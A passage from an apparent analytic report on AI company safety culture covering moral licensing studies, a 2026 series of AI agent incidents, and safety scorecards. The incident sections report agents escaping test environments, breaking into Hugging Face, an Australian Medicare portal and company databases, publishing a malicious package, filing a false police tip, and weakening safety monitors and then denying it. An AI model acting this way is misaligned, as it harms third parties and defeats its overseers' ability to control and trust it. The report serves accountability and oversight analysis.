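Employees also have to believe the company's values are sincere. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), an earlier survey of about 200 full-time employees, found that an employer's social responsibility reduced how much people said they would lie to it, but only if they thought it was really doing good. If this carries over, staff who catch an AI company in an obvious hypocrisy may stop feeling bound by its values when the company most needs them to uphold those values.

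### The experiments on moral licensing

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a good deed could license a bad one. With moral credits, someone who has done good feels entitled to do something they know is wrong. With moral credentials, the good deed makes the later act look innocent to the person doing it. For example, a manager who has just hired a woman may feel that his next decision can't be sexist, because he has shown that he isn't. Credentials seem the more likely danger at an AI company. Its staff could easily assume that a launch must be careful because careful people approved it, but hardly any of them would think that their past caution entitled them to a reckless launch.

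Early research suggested that moral licensing was real but modest. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than one who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure is probably too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Licensing via Credentials* that when other researchers corrected for this, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to slightly below zero. Xiao and colleagues also repeated one of the field's founding experiments, from 2001, with 932 new participants. Participants first chose among five job applicants. For some, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black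 man, which made an unprejudiced choice easy. All participants then said whether a different job would suit a man, or a white person, better. In the original experiment, those given the easy unprejudiced choice were more willing to express a preference that looked prejudiced. In the repeat, the effect was close to zero for race and ran in the opposite direction for gender.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the newest large review, offers a way to reconcile these results. It combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone was watching. After correcting for publication bias, it found an effect of 0.51 when participants knew that others could see their choices and about zero when nobody was watching. Rotella and colleagues think people license themselves mainly because they have built a good reputation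 with an audience and can risk harming it a little. That would explain why so many online replications fail.

If the review is right, AI companies should worry, because their leaders constantly act in front of an audience. The riskiest moment for a safety company would be just after the public has praised it. But the result for watched participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the plausible effect size ranges from zero to 0.79. The experiments also involve strangers making small, often hypothetical choices a few minutes apart, while a release decision takes many people, including lawyers, weeks or months. The review is not an argument against audits, because auditors, unlike the experimenters, can penalise a bad choice.

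### Responsible companies that misbehave

Two well-known studies are closer to a business setting. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people and found that 24% more of them shirked when the employer promoted its good works. Their earlier working paper found a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers. Both increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 workers would have shirked anyway, a 24% increase brings the number to 124.

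Workers were hired to transcribe images and got part of their pay in advance, so they could cheat by taking the money and leaving or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. Chicago Booth reports from the earlier version that the share of cheats was highest when the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf, about 30% above the group that heard nothing about donations. Burbano and Chiles point out that in a 2017 version the main result was statistically significant only with that wording, which few real companies would use. In their own experiments on the same online market, they found that an employer's good works made workers more honest.

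The findings may differ because workers feel licensed to misbehave by good deeds they see as their own, but feel bound to behave well by good deeds they see as their employer's. If so, staff at a safety company are closer to List and Momeni's workers, because many of them see the mission as their own work. But the comparison has a large gap, because all these workers cheated their employer, while the worry about AI companies is that loyal staff will take risks with other people's safety on the company's behalf. Burbano and Chiles deliberately left out misconduct that benefits the employer. An identity that makes staff more honest towards their company might also make them less critical of what it does to outsiders.

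The other study, *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013), looked at whole companies. It predicted that firms with a record of social responsibility would later do more irresponsible things. The sample was 49 firms from the 2002 Fortune 500 whose chief executives had received enough press coverage to study. According to Nealon, who described the results for the University of California, Riverside, they matched the prediction, and the pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image. There was about one irresponsible act for every five responsible ones. Nealon's example is BP, whose chief executive praised its safety record in 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people.

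This evidence is limited because the sample is small and the firms were not randomly assigned to behave well. A firm that does more of everything will do more good and more bad things, and one that expects trouble may start giving to charity in advance. The result about chief executives is harder to attribute to other causes, and it fits AI companies better because several of their leaders often talk about safety. But it is still a correlation across 49 firms, most of which sold nothing like AI.

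*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* combines company records with experiments on managers, which helps separate cause from correlation. It argues that managers feel good about themselves and relax when their firm beats its social target, and try to make amends when it falls short. An AI company compares itself mostly with other AI companies. If those companies are careless, it can beat its target without being safe, and then relax.

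### Good motives in place of checks

Besides licensing, a safety identity could make a company take more risks in ways that don't require anyone to feel entitled to misbehave. For example, the company may believe that delay only helps worse actors. This belief can be true, but it can also become impossible to refute, because the company can treat careless rivals as a reason to stay ahead and strong rivals as a reason to keep up. Thompson's theory that Anthropic serves its own interests without noticing relies on a belief like this. Anthropic's policy names a few rare situations in which rivals' conduct would make it delay, so the belief hasn't become impossible to refute there.

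Trust can also lower caution, because people who have known each other for years and share a cause don't enjoy asking one another for proof. Saunders thinks this problem is more fundamental than financial incentives. He argues that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be relied on to think critically about how it might go wrong, and he wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that could end in disaster. The engineer who built a safeguard knows the most about it but also has the most reason to hope it works. A safety company is especially likely to overlook this conflict, because it may assume that she is the best judge of the safeguard.

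A company's safety identity can also mislead outsiders. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that Anthropic's talk of virtue and constitutions may obscure who holds power over its models and who is accountable for them. People who are reassured that Claude has a good character can be distracted from the separate question of whether anyone can overrule Anthropic.

A company that is sure of its own understanding may also dismiss criticism as ignorance. Saunders sees something like this in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have created a state office with experts on frontier models. The office could have advised the attorney general but not fined anyone. Anthropic helped get the office removed from the bill, arguing that its mandate was vague and that it might follow a political agenda.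 Saunders thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve the office instead. He acknowledges that after the bill was amended, Anthropic reassessed it and called its burden feasible.

Anthropic's clashes with the federal government in 2026 make the fear of a political agenda look more reasonable. But a government without its own experts has to rely on the companies or guess, so keeping officials ignorant is a poor way to protect against uninformed decisions.

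### Telling restraint from licence

A licensing effect at an AI company would look like a careful decision followed by a careless one. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, won praise for it, and then hid the limits on Fable 5 in June. That is the order the theory predicts, but a company that makes many decisions will often follow a careful one with a careless one by chance.

To find a real effect, researchers would have to compare how often careless decisions follow careful ones with how often they follow other decisions. If the true rates were 35% and 20%, they would need about 138 careful decisions and 138 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no AI company makes that many important releases. They would also have to agree on which decisions were careless.

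A more practical test would be whether a company's staff judge their own company more leniently. An outside auditor could take a real safety argument for releasing a model, remove the names, and give it to staff who hadn't seen it. The auditor would tell half of them that it came from their own company and the other half that it came from a rival. If identity works as a restraint, staff should be at least as strict with the argument when they think it is their own company's. If it works as a licence, they should accept from their own company what they would reject from a competitor. Staff might also be more lenient because they may have good grounds to think their colleagues test more thoroughly. The auditor could reduce that problem by including all the test results in the document, so that readers had less to take on trust.

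An auditor could also use the company's records to list each time an employee formally asked for a delay, what the delay would have cost, what management decided, and where the employee worked a year later. At a company whose safety identity makes it more cautious, some of those requests would succeed even when the delay was expensive and nobody outside would have heard about the request. The employees who made the requests would still work there and still raise objections.

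## Agent incidents of 2026: who found them and who was told

When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and argue about the decision, but they see almost nothing of what models do during training, in tests or in the company's own work. This mattered in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were running powerful agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves), and some of these agents got into other people's computers. Several of the victims found out only because the company running the agent searched its own records and told them.

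### What OpenAI published and what others found

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its investigation's findings on August 26, the same day that two independent research firms published their own reports.

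But OpenAI knew of more incidents than it had described. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, citing Reuters, reports that by the end of July OpenAI's review had found other cases of agents escaping their test environments. In early September, researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, also citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI had learned of this weeks earlier and kept quiet while it dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face incident. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. At Vanderbilt University, they requested a single news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

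OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a fair reason for researchers, who learn less from a second example of a known failure than from the first and don't want to read 80 nearly identical reports. But it doesn't apply to the people who run the forum, who needed to know what had happened to their site.

OpenAI then began to publish much more. It released six reports in September, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing. One published case can cover many separate runs, so the two counts may not be comparable. If they are, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of the alleged cases by October 16.

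### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach is the best publicly documented incident because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them in chronological order. On June 18, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models.

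OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On September 10, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address where members of the public report security flaws. The company offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

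The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia checked that inbox only once a day. It read the email on September 11, confirmed the flaw on September 15, and took nine days in all to get the news to the prime minister's office. Sending the email to a better address would have helped. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on the Guardian, reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman earlier in September and that Altman didn't mention the breach.

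OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Some delay is defensible, because a hasty warning with the wrong facts can waste everyone's time. But the agent had got in through a flaw in a government server, and the flaw was still there when Services Australia looked for it in September. A two-line email in August would have been enough to get it fixed. Instead, for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw that the server's owner did not, and anyone else could have found it.

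OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) on September 28, after the breach was already in the news. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had by then given notice of a sixth Australian government site. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

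### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic started looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

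All three incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

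Anthropic published its findings a week after its first search, the fastest response of the year, although it could have told only the three organisations, in private. OpenAI's disclosure was also valuable because it led a competitor to check its own records within two days. But the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for months before anyone looked.

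The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and it overlooked the set of tests containing this incident, which had also been connected to the internet. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit that was to review the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Relying on Claude to check Claude's conduct is a little uncomfortable, although no human team could read 9.2 million transcripts.

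An outside body, the British AI Security Institute, found the next incident. It reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a hacking test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. Government testers can evidently run unsafe tests too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

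Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the institute found about one in five. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of those runs probably never reached the internet. Anthropic's low rate may therefore mostly reflect how rarely the model had the opportunity to misbehave. The institute's 43 runs are probably better evidence of what the model does when it has that opportunity.

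### A false tip to the police

On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description around the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had instructions not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

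Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on local television news. The company told the police on October 7, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) confirms, and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip in their records, where the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

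The harm was small, mostly because a spam filter caught the tip. A detective who read it might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

### Two delays of nearly the same length

| Incident | Happened | Found | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, German wiki** | From mid-May | OpenAI knew weeks before outside researchers published | Unclear | Early September |
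| **OpenAI, Medicare portal** | June 18 | By August 12, in OpenAI's review | September 10 | September |
| **Anthropic, three organisations** | From April | July 24, in Anthropic's review | July 27, though one had still not responded | July 30 |
| **Anthropic, fourth organisation** | January | August, while preparing records for METR | By September 9 | September 9 |
| **Anthropic, Philadelphia police** | July 18 | September 28, in Anthropic's logs | October 7 | October 9 |

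The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about their incident and Services Australia waited 84, but the delays divided differently between detection and reporting. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip and nine more to report it. OpenAI took at most 55 days to notice the Services Australia breach and at least 29 more to report it. Slow detection means that monitoring is weak, which a company can fix with better tools and more staff. Once a company has found an incident, it chooses how long to wait before telling the victim, and OpenAI did much worse on this even though its incident was more serious.

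Anthropic's nine days aren't obviously good either. It had taken only three to notify the companies in July, when it had more to untangle.

### Whether any rule required notice

Apparently no rule written for this situation required the companies to report these incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events. It isn't clear that the Medicare breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), though Australia now plans to require rapid notification. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks with governments, but that promise didn't commit them to telling a particular victim by a particular date.

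The companies' safety frameworks didn't fill the gap. Their requirements mostly apply once a model has crossed a capability threshold and is then released or deployed internally. The disputed safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, applied to "large-scale internal deployment". Most of these incidents happened before deployment, during training or the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still have a model attack a third party's server during the test that determines which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic reached roughly this conclusion in July, when it wrote that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

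CTech reports that OpenAI conceded its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. OpenAI promised to write a framework for reporting them. That would be useful, but it would be another voluntary commitment. Johnston wants the law to cover these incidents instead.

### Choosing what to tell

The public has good reason to be grateful to both companies, because most of what it knows about these incidents comes from them. In several cases, nobody else could have found out. Anthropic published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 released the malicious package so that outsiders could study it. If critics treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies will learn to stop looking for incidents.

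Comparing companies by the number of incidents they publish can be unfair to those that search more thoroughly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One searches nearly all its logs and publishes 18 incidents, while the other searches a tenth of its logs and publishes two. The first looks nine times as dangerous only because it searched more of its logs.

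Still, the companies decided what to publish, when, and how to word it. Anthropic said in its first report in July that OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment using a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude's environment was already open. This difference is real, but some summaries missed it (Faegre Drinker described both as escapes). Anthropic also judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated.

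Six weeks later, Anthropic published an experiment that weakened its earlier explanation. It had edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic now called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. It deserves credit for running the experiment and publishing the result, but most of the press coverage had appeared during the six weeks when readers had only the more comfortable explanation.

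Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covers models that ran commands on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every agency. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without that information outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusion that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic's summary lists incidents like the Philadelphia case as "submitting a sensitive form", while the police talked about grieving families. The public could compare the two accounts only because the police spoke publicly.

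### Google, Meta and xAI

In July Anthropic encouraged other AI developers to search their records as it had done. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published anything comparable. Perhaps their agents behaved better or had less access to the internet. The companies may also not have looked, or may have looked and told only the victims. Outsiders can't tell which, and the companies aren't obliged to say.

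The problem probably extends beyond two companies, since the others also train agents and test them on hacking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that many experts were questioning the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, two firms that profess to be working to keep AI from becoming dangerous. The questions are fair, but they focused on the companies that had supplied the evidence. If a safety identity influenced Anthropic's decision to search for incidents, that counts in favour of having one. The case is weaker for OpenAI, which began its search after its agents had attacked a well-known company.

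A week before OpenAI's disclosure, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an outside American body, funded by the industry, to test frontier models before deployment. Testing would be voluntary at first. Such a body might catch a dangerous model before its public release. It would do less about incidents during training, and the British institute's experience suggests it would need to be careful with its own tests.

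### Watching agents inside the company

Both companies tightened their oversight after the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests of its unreleased models and found configuration mistakes that the models had used, but none that led to a break-in elsewhere.

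These measures address the July incidents well but the Philadelphia one poorly. In the Philadelphia test, the model was already on sale and had been given internet access deliberately, so neither the new alarm nor the search of unreleased models seems designed to catch an incident like that. In October Anthropic took the much blunter step of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also said it was changing its training, because most of the October cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The suspension limits Anthropic's testing, since some abilities are hard to test offline, but Anthropic itself will decide when its monitoring is good enough to end it.

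OpenAI paused a training run in August and also built the monitors that read its models' reasoning. This kind of monitoring may be becoming less effective. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News, one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A company can't rely on its agents' accounts of what they did, and if the agents can change the monitoring, it can't fully rely on its own records either. It could keep a copy of the logs where no agent can reach them and give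 an outside reviewer access, so that the reviewer could search for incidents without waiting for the company to decide that a search was worthwhile.

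## How companies score against their own commitments

Disputed releases and rogue agents get attention because something went wrong, so they may not be typical of how AI companies behave. Researchers have also tried to measure the whole industry by listing what companies promised, or ought to promise, and scoring each company on every item. In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, compared company policies with 42 practices set out by the British government and found that no company met more than 82% of them. The top scores in three larger studies since then are 83%, 34% and a C+. The scores differ so much mainly because some schemes are far stricter than others.

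### Sixteen companies and the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and checked them against what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Random answers would have matched about half the time, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

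OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average score was about 53%. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had standing arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government.

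The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. (A table in the same paper gives 23%. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which gets zero in the text and 100% in the table.)

### How a company earns a point

One of the three indicators for weight security concerns employees who might steal a model. The companies had promised the White House "a robust insider threat detection program", as good as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if its public documents showed that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. OpenAI got no point. Anthropic got no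 point on the next indicator, limiting access to the weights, because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention weights.

Nobody tested whether Anthropic's programme would catch a thief, and OpenAI may have had a better one that it did not disclose. Companies have a respectable reason for secrecy, since publishing details of their security could help someone get past it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The study's main weakness is therefore that a zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept it privately. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators publicly, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

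Some scores are also too generous. The companies did best on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but a company that makes no audio or image models automatically gets all four points for this. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. If those points were left out of both its score and the total, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. The good result for watermarking is still mostly real, because the eight companies that do make such models averaged 84% on these indicators.

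### Twelve safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish frameworks, and anyone can check whether they did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not, including all three that it counts as Chinese.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that existed. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A passing mention of a practice earned 10%, and a detailed commitment earned 75% or more. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

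Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Suppose, for example, that one framework scores 80% on testing and 10% on oversight, while another scores 20% and 60%. They average 45% and 40%, but a company that combined the first one's testing with the second one's oversight would score 70%. Some company has already made each of the promises behind the 54%, which weakens the excuse that better promises are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent them.

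That argument has limits. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise. No one has shown, either, that one company could keep all the best promises at once.

No framework set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

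Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. The weights also reflect their own judgement, and they disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is now out of date because it includes credit for the promise to pause, which Anthropic has since withdrawn.

The study also shows how companies changed their frameworks. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August omitted the thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but a later version dropped the figure. Stelling and colleagues note that without an explanation, outsiders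 can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from a promise. They credit Anthropic for explaining its own retreat at length.

### Risk culture on paper

SaferAI also scored three aspects of culture separately. One was risk culture, meaning how far staff think about risk in their daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%. Its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic got 50% for mandatory security training, and xAI got 50% partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

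Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% on whether staff can speak up. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework didn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon all scored 50% on the third measure, the tone set by leaders.

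These scores are based on companies' descriptions of their culture, which are easy to write. xAI scored as well as Anthropic on risk culture, yet when the Future of Life Institute looked at a wider range of evidence, it found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's promise about contracts is more valuable than these descriptions, because a former employee could publicly hold the company to it.

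### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index is the broadest of the three studies. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks, harm already done and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers read evidence gathered up to June 3, including survey answers from five of the companies. They then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

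| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Index, Summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
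| **xAI** | Not scored | 16% | 0.65 |
| **Mistral** | Not scored | No framework | 0.33 |

The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. No company received a grade higher than a D+ for its plans to control far more capable AI.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Even so, Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-, because the reviewers judged it the most detailed.

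The index's main weakness is that outsiders cannot reproduce its grades. The reviewers chose their own weights, their individual grades are confidential, and some did not grade every area. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is probably meaningless, and OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in one place and a C+ in another. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades are averaged expert opinion, not an audit.

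Experts reading public documents can also miss a great deal. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its evidence ended seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers had spotted a related problem, that OpenAI completed its outside testing only after staff had used a model widely for some time, but they couldn't grade incidents that nobody had told them about.

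### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The index also scores companies on whether they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with a political demand.

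That indicator can't matter much, because it is one of ten in one of six areas and with equal weights would make up less than 2% of the total. The reviewers' outlook matters more, but it seems likelier to lower every company's grades than to change their order, so it would be reasonable to trust the ranking more than the Fs. If a reader who doubts that AI could escape human control leaves out the grades for "existential safety", the top four companies stay in the same order.

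The French company Mistral lets anyone download its models, and it told Axios that the index penalises this approach. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can study an open model instead of trusting "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors". The complaint has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops people from training away a model's safeguards, which Mistral can hardly do once people have the model on their own computers. But removing safeguards is also a real danger, and Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard open models. Mistral also published no framework after signing the Seoul commitments, although it could have published one without closing its models.

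The index may do some good even if its grades are rough. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He isn't a neutral source, but companies would have little reason to answer the survey's 35 questions if they didn't care about their grades.

### What the scores leave out

A company's disclosures can make its conduct look better or worse than it is, as with the scores for weight security. The Future of Life Institute reduces the problem by including safety benchmarks and reported incidents, but it still has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

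A company can also write a good framework and not follow it. xAI set one of the industry's few numerical limits, on dishonesty, and released a model that far exceeded it. A vaguer rule would have been almost impossible to break. Suppose one company makes 20 measurable promises and keeps 16, while another makes two vague ones that nobody can show it broke. The second appears to have the better record, 100% against 80%, but most people would consider the first safer. A fair score would therefore have to measure both how much a company promised and how much of that it did.

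No study has yet scored companies against their own safety frameworks. Reviewers for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index saw a persistent gap between the companies' published frameworks and their practice. They may well be right, but they judged practice mostly from what the companies had chosen to publish.

### Whether a safety identity goes with better scores

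Anthropic defines itself by safety more than any other large developer, and it came first in two of the three studies and second in the other. This is only weak evidence that a safety identity makes a company more careful. Even a random ranking of the index's nine companies would put Anthropic first one time in nine. The three results also aren't independent, because the index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

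OpenAI scored one point below Anthropic on frameworks and three points above it on the White House commitments. OpenAI also began with a safety mission, so its scores might be evidence that a safety identity helps, but its safety staff had been leaving for years by the time SaferAI scored it. NVIDIA, which mostly sells chips, scored higher than both on risk culture.

Anthropic's scores have several other possible explanations. A company full of safety researchers will write a lot about safety, and companies score higher for writing in all three studies. Anthropic also published the first framework of this kind, so it helped shape ideas of what a good one contains. Size and public scrutiny probably matter too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six include Amazon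 and Meta, which few people would call safety organisations.

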